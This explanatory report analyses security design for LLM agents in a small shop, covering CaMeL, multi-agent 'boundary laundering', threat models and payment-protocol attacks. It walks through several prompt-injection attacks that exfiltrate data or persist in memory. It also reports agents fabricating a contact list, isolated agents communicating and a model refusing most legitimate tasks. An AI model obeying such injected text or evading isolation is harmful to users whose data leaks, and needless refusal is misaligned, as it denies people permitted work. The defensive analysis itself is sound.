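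Different AI coding tools tend to make the same security mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three coding tools identical requests for small automation scripts and found the same kinds of flaw in the same places. Every script that sent email could be made to run code hidden in its template, and only three flaws were unique to one tool. A model can still recognise flaws that it failed to avoid while writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of code that they had proved to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security problems. The models recognised 70 and missed the other 19 (21.3%), so a review is worth having but will not catch everything. Since all 89 were vulnerable, the test did not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

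Whether a second model's review improves the code depends on which model does the reviewing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's drafts without running the code.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
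| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As the reviewer, GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's programs and broke 13 that had worked. It could change them because the reviewer in this experiment returns a final program instead of only accepting or rejecting the draft. That makes the reviewer a second author whose work nobody reviews. Under separation of duties, the reviewer would approve one exact version or send it back, and any later edit would cancel the approval, just as changing a byte cancels Jing's approval.

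Human reviewers of AI code also become less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they think habit is the likelier explanation because the reviewers who approved more also commented less.

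Code review also comes too late to prevent some harms, because a coding agent can delete files or send data before anyone sees a pull request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore advises teams to treat approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code as separate checks.

The shop would face all of this the first time it asked a coding agent to change the policy gate. The gate's reliability would then depend on the model that wrote the change and perhaps on another that reviewed it. Running the code helps, since it exposed all four of Jing's defects. But if a model also writes the tests, the code and the tests can share the same misreading of the refund policy, much as one ambiguous specification misled several of the agents that Ron and colleagues tested. Someone at the shop who knows the policy should therefore write the expected results before any model sees the task.

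## Do separately secured parts stay secure when they are joined?

The shop can secure every part of its assistant and still lose that security when it connects the parts. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in CaMeL, Google DeepMind's extension of the dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that plans actions never reads untrusted text. CaMeL gives a single agent a precise guarantee, so researchers can check whether it holds when several such agents work together.

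### How CaMeL protects one agent

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as two models and an interpreter. The planning model receives only the trusted request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model. The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the program. It tracks where each value came from, including which other values went into it, and checks each tool call against a policy before allowing it.

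In the shop, the trusted request would be the standing instructions for handling emails. The program would fetch the email, ask the quarantined model for an order number, look up the order, have a reply drafted and send it. A policy could allow text derived from an order record to go only to the address on that order. The policy matters because a hostile email can still influence the values that the steps use, as in plan-then-execute.

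Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity, which plan-then-execute also provides, more precisely. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which branch runs but cannot add a branch. A single CaMeL agent has this property because its planning model writes the program without seeing untrusted data.

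### A database entry that became an instruction

Larger applications often have an orchestrating agent that calls other agents as tools. The security guarantee fails here because each called agent treats its caller as its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running on GPT-5.2. One could query a database, another could send Slack messages and emails, and an orchestrator directed them both. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack then went as follows:

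1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that would get the applicant data from the database agent, have a quarantined model summarise it, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent ran its query and returned the result, which its planning model never saw.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which now contained the planted instruction, into the sentence it sent to the notification agent.
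4. The notification agent took that whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address.

The first two agents ran the same programs as without the attack. The notification agent also followed a plan based on what it had received as trusted input. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", because text that one agent handles as untrusted data reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction.

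The applicants' details also lost their provenance, because the notification agent's planning model copied them into its program as literal text. That agent's interpreter had no record that they came from a database, so a policy against sending private data to outsiders would not have stopped them from being sent, although a fixed list of permitted recipients would still have worked.

Protecting each agent separately does stop some attacks. In another test, an attack used public data to try to make a database agent read a private table. The attack required adding a step to that agent's own plan, and it failed in all five trials.

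### Why the guarantee fails in general

Peters-Gill and colleagues then prove that the example generalises. They consider systems in which the agents form a tree, with the user at the top and every other agent taking instructions from one parent. They make two assumptions about what users can ask for. First, for any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result. Second, for any two of an agent's tools, some instruction makes the agent call one and then use the result in its call to the other. Calling another agent counts as a tool call.

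Under these assumptions, a system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data does not have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does. The proof is based on an agent that can call such a tool and its neighbours in the tree.

- If the agent has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child's plan now depends on untrusted data.
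- If the agent has a parent, some instruction makes the parent ask it for the tool's result, and then call the same agent again with a request that depends on that result. The agent's second plan depends on untrusted data.

Every agent in a system of two or more has a parent or a child, so one of the cases always applies.

The assumptions are mild for general-purpose agents, which usually pass along whatever text they receive. However, the claim is only that some instruction breaks the guarantee. It doesn't cover how many ordinary tasks do so or how easily an attacker could profit. The definition is also strict. If the shop's orchestrator puts a customer's order number into its request to another agent, that agent's plan counts as depending on untrusted data, even though an attacker can do little with eight digits.

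A common practice makes the problem more likely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, found that companies with customer-facing agents often have one agent pass a query to a specialist agent along with the entire original context. This prevents misunderstandings, but it also gives the specialist any hostile text the first agent received.

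### Separate channels for instructions and data

The repair, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into two parts. In the job applicant example, the orchestrator's call would become:

```
notification_agent(
  message="Send the text in 'summary' to Julie on Slack.",
  variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The child's planning model reads the message but not the values in the variables. Its program can fetch a variable by name at run time, much like a parameterised query, so the summary reaches Slack without passing through the planning model.

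The interpreter refuses any call whose message depends on a tool's output, because the parent's planning model might put a summary in the message even if asked to use the two channels properly. The interpreter also keeps each variable's provenance attached as the value passes between agents, so a policy about private data still works in the receiving agent.

The first of these rules is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request, so each message in that plan is trusted. Each child's plan is therefore trusted too, and the same holds for the child's own children. Replacing every call with the plan of the agent it calls gives one large plan for the whole system, and no step in that plan came from untrusted data.

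Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the repair on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The original tasks and attacks target single agents, so they divided its tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They paired the legitimate tasks with the attackers' goals, which gave 949 cases for each model.

| Model | Legitimate tasks completed, with no attack or protection | Attack success, no protection | Each agent protected | With the repair |
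|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.2% and zero is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, so the test alone would be weak evidence for the repair. The stronger evidence is that all of those attacks worked by boundary laundering, which the repair rules out by design. The 0.2% is also a poor guide to the risk of leaving the boundaries open, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the boundaries would target them.

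Most of the loss of utility comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial equipment tasks that an orchestrator divides among four specialised agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the program was already fixed when the data arrived. A CaMeL agent can only follow the branches its planning model wrote in advance, so it can't try something else after an unexpected result, as an ordinary agent can. In some failures, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and its parent's program continued as if nothing had changed.

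Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies, so the results concern only the order and choice of actions. They also acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits a weakness from CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data decided which branch of the program set it. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter catches every such dependency, but the current interpreter does not.

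### What a choice between two harmless messages can reveal

Branches can also leak secrets even when all the tags are correct. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed single agents mathematically and verified the results with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is insecure if an attacker can learn something from it that no input to the reference agent would reveal. Information that the task discloses anyway does not count as a leak.

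Suppose the shop's quarantined model reads a customer's email together with a private staff note, which may say the customer is suspected of fraud. The interpreter tags the model's answer as private because one of its inputs was private, and a policy blocks any outgoing message with that tag. Dongol proves that a design like this is secure however the quarantined model behaves, provided the attacker cannot see the contents of blocked messages. However, the policy also blocks legitimate replies that drew on the note.

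To get replies out, the shop might change the program so that it asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and sends one of two standard letters depending on the answer. Both letters are public text, so the policy allows them. But a hostile email can now tell the quarantined model to answer "yes" only if the note mentions fraud, and the sender can tell from the letter whether it does. Dongol's version has the same structure. The plan sends a 1 or a 0, and the agent leaks information even though every message passes the tag check.

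One letter reveals only one bit, but an attacker can send more emails. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, which would cover most postcodes or dates of birth.

CaMeL has a STRICT mode intended to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol modelled only the normal mode and left STRICT mode for future work. The simplest protection for the shop is to keep private notes out of any model call that also contains a stranger's email, because the answer then cannot depend on the notes.

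A blocked request can reveal a secret in the same way. Dongol considers an agent that may fetch only one approved newsletter page. An injected instruction tells it to fetch that page if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The control correctly blocks the attacker's page, but anyone who can see whether a request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

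Dongol also shows that security can fail when a single agent gains a second tool. In one example, a user asks an agent that has the user's account number in memory to summarise an email. With only inbox access, the agent may read a hostile instruction but cannot send anything out. With only a tool that fetches web pages, it never reads the instruction. With both, it can follow an instruction in the email to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address.

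A reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub followed this pattern. The user asked the agent to look at open issues in a public repository, and the agent could also read the user's private repositories. An attacker had filed an issue telling the agent to gather information about the repository's author and publish it. The agent did so in a public pull request that included private data. Reading public issues, reading private code and opening pull requests are all ordinary permissions for a coding assistant.

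The same problem limits sandboxes, and Chu calls it semantic privilege escalation. An access control system that judges each call separately cannot detect it.

Dividing the permissions among several agents does not solve the problem if the agents can talk to each other. The shop might let one agent read customer records and another post public replies to product reviews. Neither can leak a customer's address alone, but the first can pass it to the second, which can publish it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point with an example of three capabilities, in which the forbidden one requires the other two together. Two agents that each have one of those two can reach the forbidden capability only by combining them. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent this joint requirement, so a reviewer who relies on one will miss the risk.

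Testing agents one by one also misses harm that arises only when they are joined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives an example of two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone. One never requests a tool, and the other does nothing unless it hears from another agent, so only a test of the pair could reveal the harm.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents deal with strangers to limit the harm their agents could do "collectively" through the actions available to them. They also recommend testing the assembled system over many rounds, starting with a few agents in a sandbox and introducing faults such as corrupted messages. They admit that this takes a lot of resources, because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to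 different outcomes.

A system can also check combinations while it runs. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested a control that reviews the combined output of several agents before the system uses it. In controlled experiments, the control cut the rate of prohibited combinations getting through from 86.0% to zero, and the agents still delivered everything they were authorised to supply. A design passed their test only if it both blocked prohibited uses and completed permitted ones. The method depends on someone first deciding which combinations are prohibited.

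Dongol's solution is to remove every tool that injected text could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restore any of them. The agent is then secure whatever its plan. Removing a tool even one step after the read leaves a gap in which the model may follow the injected instructions. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the timing of that call does not depend on secrets or on how the control responds. The shop could remove its assistant's web access this way, but a support assistant has to send email after reading email, so it needs a different safeguard for replies.

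### Connections outside the design

Multi-CaMeL covers calls from a parent agent to its child. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that share memory, exchange messages through a queue or call each other in a loop. They suggest extending the same principle to every connection, so that information never becomes more trusted just by passing from one agent to another.

An agent's memory connects each session to later ones. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT, known as SpAIware, in which a document or web page made the model save an instruction to its long-term memory. The instruction loaded into every later conversation and made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages, which sent those messages to the attacker. Restoring an agent's tools at the start of each session is reasonable if no untrusted content carries over from earlier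 sessions, but in this attack the saved instruction did. Treating the memory as untrusted content, like a web page, fixes the problem in Dongol's model.

Connections between companies' systems can have a similar weakness. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a client that trusts one server, which quietly passes the client's requests on to another. Text that an attacker plants on the second server reaches the client through the first, and the client has no way to check where it came from.

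Provenance can be lost even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude model to look up the list, and that model created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who created the file, and from what evidence, would have let the agents distinguish it from a genuine one.

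Agents may find a way to communicate even when no connection between them is intended. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had done so.

### Do stronger models remove the need for division?

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so the shop could reasonably ask why it should accept a design that completes fewer tasks instead of buying a better model.

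Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the model's resistance to stronger ones. They cite a large public competition in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model tested. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that most of the published defences they tested failed once the attacks adapted. Even for the benchmark's own attacks, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.5's result reaches 0.4%, or one attack in 250.

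Among the other models, there is no simple link between ability and resistance. Claude Fable 5, the other of the two strongest, let through 1.5% of the attacks, while the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, let through only 2.1%. Flash Lite completed barely a quarter of its legitimate tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. They were capable enough to do what an attacker asked but much less able to recognise that they should not.

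A cautious model can also refuse legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks even when there was no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with prompt injection, in which case it might refuse less in ordinary use.

Better models also lose less performance when an agent is divided, because they write plans that anticipate more of what can happen. On AssetOpsBench, the two strongest models lost the least performance on average from protecting each agent, though the trend across models was not perfectly regular. Better models therefore reduce both the risk of leaving an agent undivided and the performance lost by dividing it, and the evidence does not show which will fall faster.

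Stronger models may also be harder to confine. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that traditional methods of finding and narrowing hidden channels may no longer be enough as agents become more strategic and communicate in more complex ways. A design that relies on two agents being unable to cooperate becomes less safe as they get better at finding ways to cooperate.

Some protections may be worthwhile for the shop and others not. With a full CaMeL design, the assistant would complete noticeably fewer tasks, even with the best models tested. A policy gate in front of the payment service has a much smaller effect, and in Jing's tests a gate without a sandbox did not block any ordinary task. The shop could reasonably rely on a strong model and a simple gate while refunds are capped at $200, and reconsider if it let the assistant change customers' bank details.

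## How does dividing an application change its threat model?

To choose between a strong model behind a simple gate and a more fully divided application, the shop needs to know what an attacker could do to each version of its assistant. A data-flow diagram shows where the customer's email enters the assistant, but not how much harm the email can do once a model obeys instructions in it.

### Putting an attacker in the model's place

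*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a threat-modelling method called Models-As-Threat-Actors. An analyst imagines that a hostile person has taken the model's place and lists what that person could read, change or send. The designers then remove any access they would not give that person directly.

Any stranger can write to the model's context in the monolithic assistant by sending an email. This comes close to giving strangers a login that can read every order and pay refunds, which the shop would never do.

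In practice, the method comes down to four steps:

1. List every call to a model and every source of text that enters its context.
2. For each source, name the people who can write to it.
3. Suppose that the least trusted of these people chooses every word of the model's output.
4. Follow that output to every tool, store, screen and further model it reaches, and write down the worst result.

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* gives the reason for step 3, which is that a model deserves only as much trust as the least trusted author it reads. Step 4 matters because this limit also applies to any model that reads the first model's output. If a model summarises a hostile product review and another model reads the summary, the second model deserves no more trust than the reviewer.

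Step 2 is easy to get wrong because an order record looks like the shop's own data but may include a delivery note or gift message that a buyer typed. Brauchler describes an attack called parameter smuggling, which targets applications that join several fields into one prompt with line breaks between them. The attacker types line breaks and invented fields into a field they control. For example, a buyer could end a gift message with a false order total, and the model might take it for the real one.

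In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a later talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler added a table for tracing these routes. Its columns are the sources a model reads, and its rows are the places its output goes. The analyst looks for someone who can write to a source and would gain from reaching one of those places. For the shop, one cell would pair gift messages with refund amounts.

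If an analyst assumes that every model is hostile, no model can be given useful tools. The talk therefore refines the assumption so that the analyst treats a model as hostile only when it receives untrusted data. Models can also fail without an attacker, but Brauchler would still keep them. In one example, a model decides when to shut down a factory in an emergency, while ordinary code also checks for conditions known to be dangerous and stops production if the model fails to.

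In June, Willison (2026) reported that strangers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The bot had the authority to complete the whole recovery process, and the attackers needed no clever wording. If a company would not let any visitor change the email address on any account, it should not give that power to a bot that acts on any visitor's request.

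### Two quick checks

Shorter checks look for dangerous combinations of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out, and removing any one of them stops the theft. Even an image or a link can serve as the outward channel. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, and noted that companies usually fixed it by closing the outward channel.

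The check covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An assistant that could pay refunds but had no access to customer records would pass the check and could still lose the shop's money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

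- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the shop's. Its developers could let it read only emails from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient. Only the last option suits the shop, because its assistant has to read strangers' emails and look up their orders.

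Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with A and C is not safe just because it lacks private data, since an attacker can still make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system already counts as B. Meta's original diagram labelled some pairs of properties as safe. Meta has since changed the wording and describes the rule as a minimum that is not sufficient for security.

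The rule's origin supports the objection. Meta took the idea partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Willison noted in *Chromium Docs* (2025) that Chromium's programmers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A model that can't reliably separate instructions from data resembles an unsafe language that nobody can replace with a safe one. Under Chromium's rule, such a model could read untrusted text or have high privilege but not both, which is close to Brauchler's position. Meta's rule is looser because it splits privilege into two properties and lets an agent that reads untrusted text keep one of them.

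The phrase "change state" is also unclear. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether it includes the agent's own internal state. If it doesn't, an agent could save instructions from a hostile email to its memory without counting as having C. The instructions would then take effect in a later session when the agent has B and C. Supervision is also a weak fallback, because people often approve requests without reading them. Meta itself gives blind confirmation as an example of how a compliant design can fail.

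Both checks apply to one agent at a time, so a divided system can fail even when every part passes, for example when one agent's data becomes another's instructions. They can also flag a harmless part. The model that drafts the shop's replies reads a stranger's email and an order record, and its text leaves the shop, so it technically has all of Willison's dangerous capabilities. The design is acceptable because code sends the reply only to the address on the order, so the data goes to the person it concerns. When applying either check, the shop should ask whom the data must stay private from.

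### Two threat models of the shop's assistant

Both versions of the assistant protect the same assets: the customer records, the money in the payment account, and customers' trust in email from the shop's address. They also face the same outsiders, since anyone can send an email and any buyer can type text into an order. The tables below apply the four steps to each component, including ordinary code, which an outsider can take over only by finding a bug. The modular version follows a fixed routine, so no model plans each case.

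**Monolithic version**

| Component | Who can write to what it reads | Authority over the assets | Trust boundary | Worst result if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The shop; anyone who sends an email; buyers, through the text in their orders | Can request any order, an email to anyone, and refunds of up to $200 | Where the email enters; none between the email and the tools | Every customer record sent to a stranger, repeated refunds on any order, and fraudulent email from the shop's address |
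| Code that runs the tools | Anyone who can steer the model | Holds the one service account | None between it and the model | The same, with refunds of any size the account allows |

**Modular version**

| Component | Who can write to what it reads | Authority over the assets | Trust boundary | Worst result if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reader (model) | The shop; the sender of this email | None | Code accepts only digits and one of four request types | A wrong order number or request type |
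| Reply drafter (model) | The shop; the sender of this email; whoever typed text into this order | Sees one order; has no tools | Code chooses the recipient | A false or fraudulent reply to the address on one order |
| Orchestrator (code) | The sender of the email; both models | Can read any order, email anyone and propose refunds | The database refuses changes; the gate checks refunds | Every customer record sent to a stranger, fraudulent email, and any refund that the gate's rules allow |
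| Case store, which holds each email, order number and draft | The orchestrator, which saves text from the email and both models | None directly, but its contents go into replies and refund requests | A separate entry for each case | One customer's details or refund in another customer's case |
| Policy gate (code) | The orchestrator, which can send only an order number and an amount; staff who edit the rules | Holds the payment credential | Accepts only those two values | Refunds of any size the payment account allows |

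The orchestrator is the most worrying component of the modular version, because an attacker who controls it can still copy every customer record. But taking over the orchestrator requires finding a programming error, whereas a stranger can steer the monolithic model by writing to it. The shop could reduce the loss by having the database release an order only if the request includes the buyer's email address, so that an attacker inside the orchestrator could no longer list all the orders.

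### What the division changes

Some attacks that work on the monolithic assistant fail against the modular one if the code is correct. A hostile message, such as the email about the cracked kettle, can't make the modular assistant fetch other customers' orders or choose who receives the reply.

Other threats remain but do less damage. A misled model in the monolithic version could reveal any customer's record, while in the modular version it can reveal only one order, and only to the address already on that order. The possible loss from one false claim on the $35 kettle falls from $200 to $35.

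Dividing the application does not stop false but well-formed claims, such as a refund request for an undamaged kettle. Every component works as designed, so threat modelling that treats a model as an attacker would not reveal the problem. The shop would have to ask for a photograph, limit claims per customer, or accept the loss.

The modular version also has weaknesses that were absent or less important in the monolithic one. It relies on the sender's address, which an attacker can forge unless the shop's mail server verifies it. Someone who knows a buyer's address and order number could send a forged email that steers the drafter, and the shop would then send the buyer a fraudulent message from its genuine address. An attacker would not have needed to forge an email to exploit the monolithic assistant.

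Errors in the policy rules are another new danger. The gate's rule limits a refund to what the customer paid. If it compares the refund with the total for the whole order, a customer who bought the kettle with $145 of other goods could claim $180 for the kettle alone. An email that misleads a model one day may not work the next, but anyone who discovers a faulty rule can exploit it every time.

Attacks on a payment system show how the connections between parts can fail. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied AP2, Google's protocol for AI shopping agents that pay on a user's behalf. Users or their agents sign approvals cryptographically, so nobody can alter them afterwards. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built their own test system and attacked the steps around the signatures:

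- **A message channel.** A competitor on a shared platform gave its tool a name resembling the genuine price-quote tool. Some requests went to the competitor's tool, which collected details of live transactions. The competitor then used those details to call functions reserved for another role, because the service judged callers by the channel they used and not by their role.
- **A shared store.** One service kept payment approvals for many merchants without recording which merchant each approval belonged to. A small merchant submitted transaction references it had collected and received a payment token that belonged to a rival's customer.
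- **A changed rule.** A model compared proposed purchases with the user's limit and was supposed to raise an alarm at any excess. A new version of its prompt let it accept excesses that the context seemed to justify. The merchant's catalogue claimed that a $50 camera might need authorisation for $80, the model raised no alarm, the user approved, and the merchant charged $80.

The shop's corresponding defences are to have the gate verify which component sent each request, label every entry in the case store with its case number, and enforce the refund limit in fixed code.

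Dividing an application can also make an old attack worse. Aviv and colleagues scored the reuse of an old approval at 6.3 out of 10 when a single agent does it, and at 6.7 when several agents can use the same approval at once. The difference is small and comes from their scoring formula, not measured losses, but simultaneous reuse is a real risk. A shop that runs several copies of its refund component must prevent two copies from using the same approval at once.

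### From trusting the model to trusting code

The trusted computing base depends on the security claim. Suppose the shop claims that its assistant never sends a customer's details to someone else. In the monolithic version, this claim depends on the model, because nothing else protects the database from a hostile email. In the modular version, it depends on the orchestrator, the database, the case store, the mail server's check on senders, and the supplier's software for keeping requests apart. It no longer depends on how the reader and the drafter behave.

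The claim that no refund exceeds what the customer paid depends on the gate, its rules and the order records. But accurate replies depend on a model in both versions, so a shop that promises its customers correct information still relies on a model after dividing the application.

The shop gains from this shift because its engineers can test fixed code far more conclusively than a model. But they now have more code to get right, and the gain disappears if a model takes over that code's job. NCC Group describes designs in which a model acts as orchestrator, choosing which specialised component handles each request, and warns that this model is a single point of failure. If an attacker can write to anything the orchestrator reads, the system is effectively as exposed as one with a single model.

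### When a division adds more than it removes

The number of places where an attacker can try to get in matters less than what the attacker can do from each one. An essay that Willison (2025) quoted argued that separate models double the attack surface, meaning the number of such places. By that count the modular assistant is worse, because two models read the customer's email instead of one, but neither of them can fetch an order, choose a recipient or pay a refund.

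The objection holds when dividing an application leaves each component with the original permissions. If the shop ran its reader and drafter under the old service account and gave both of them all the tools, an attacker could cause the same loss through either one. The shop would also gain little from separating components that exchange free text, since the text can carry hostile instructions. Services shared between components can also add risk. In the study by Aviv and colleagues, the design in which several parties reached their tools through one shared layer worsened more of the attacks on an agent's context than any other design did.

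The shop can test a proposed division by working out the worst an attacker could do in each model's place, before and after the change. If the worst result doesn't shrink, the division has added code and channels without improving security. For example, adding a model to polish the tone of each reply would take no authority away from the drafter, but it would add a call, a message to pass on and another model that reads customer data. Moving the payment credential to the gate passes the test, because an attacker who sends a hostile email can then get no more than the rules allow.

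### Do adapted methods find more real threats?

Several groups have adapted threat modelling to LLM applications, most of them starting with STRIDE. Tete adds DREAD, which scores each threat by its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and applies the combination to one custom-built application, LLM-Doctor. This shows the procedure can work, but not that it finds more than STRIDE alone.

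*STRIDE-AI* (2026) reports that attacks on a small model, Llama-3-8b, succeeded 80% of the time before the paper's recommended defences were added and 15% afterwards. These figures measure the defences, not the method's ability to find threats. One of the defences put tags around a hostile email, and attackers who adapt have broken similar prompt-based defences. The test covered a single sandboxed case, and the risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a threat-modelling platform for agents, but Aviv and colleagues found no public materials for reproducing either paper's analyses.

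*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using a language model to write the threat model from a data-flow diagram and design documents. The model would also draw on STRIDE, OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. The tool would write a new threat model whenever developers added a component, which would suit an application that a team is still dividing. The proposal has had only a small trial so far. Given a description of a simple application, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo returned questions about whether to cover the whole system or one component, and which framework to use. According to the paper, there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model.

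*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works and provides STRIDE tables for four scenarios, one of them an agent that assists a user. Each threat has a severity score out of 10, and a malicious email whose hidden instruction the agent carries out scores 7.1. The tables are a good source of threats a team might overlook, such as missing logs or a dishonest insider at the hosting company. But they describe types of application rather than individual components, so both versions of the shop's assistant would start with the same table.

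OWASP's lists also remind the team of known failures. Its list for LLM applications includes excessive agency, in which a model misuses high privileges in the surrounding system, and OWASP publishes separate threat lists for agents. The team still has to match each entry to its components. For example, excessive agency applies to the monolithic assistant's model but hardly applies to the two models in the modular version.

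None of these works reports a test of whether its method or list finds more real threats than another, and neither does NCC Group. The consultancy says it has compromised dozens of AI applications, which is useful experience, but it sells security tests and gives no figures that would allow a comparison.

Aviv and colleagues come closest to a test. They compiled a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2 with MAESTRO, a framework that examines agents and their interactions. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to perform STRIDE analysis, once on each of five designs. A model compared the results with the catalogue, and the researchers checked the matches by hand. STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats at least in part. Two outside security specialists examined the other 16 and, after settling one disagreement, judged them all valid and distinct. STRIDE-GPT found nothing that the catalogue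 lacked.

The tool missed only one of the nine threats that involved a false identity, a category STRIDE covers explicitly. It missed four of the ten that manipulated what an agent reads or how it interprets a request, and four of the seven that left nobody accountable for an action. A team that relies on STRIDE alone may therefore overlook the threats most specific to language models.

The comparison is uneven because the researchers wrote the catalogue themselves and compared it with single runs of an automated tool. People using STRIDE with equal effort might have found more threats. The counts also include threats that are plausible but untested, since the researchers built working attacks only for the eight they rated highest.

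They also built a scanner that looks for these threats in an application's code and behaviour. On a design with several cooperating agents, it found three of the five expected threats. One of the two it missed was a chain of agents whose individually valid actions add up to a purchase beyond what the user wanted.

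## Who may see what, and who may do what?

The threat model of the modular assistant lists what each component can reach, but the shop still has to choose and enforce those limits. It can control the data a model learns from, the text that code puts into a context, and the actions that software carries out. Control over training data is the weakest, because after training only the model's own behaviour could prevent a secret in that data from leaking.

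### Secrets in the training data

Suppose the shop wants replies that sound like its best clerks, so it trains the drafting model further on five years of support emails. Those emails contain names, addresses and complaints. In a database, each customer has a separate record, and the database can check who is asking before it returns one. Training instead adjusts weights that the model uses for every reply. The weights contain no separate customer records, so code cannot check whether a particular reader may see a particular email.

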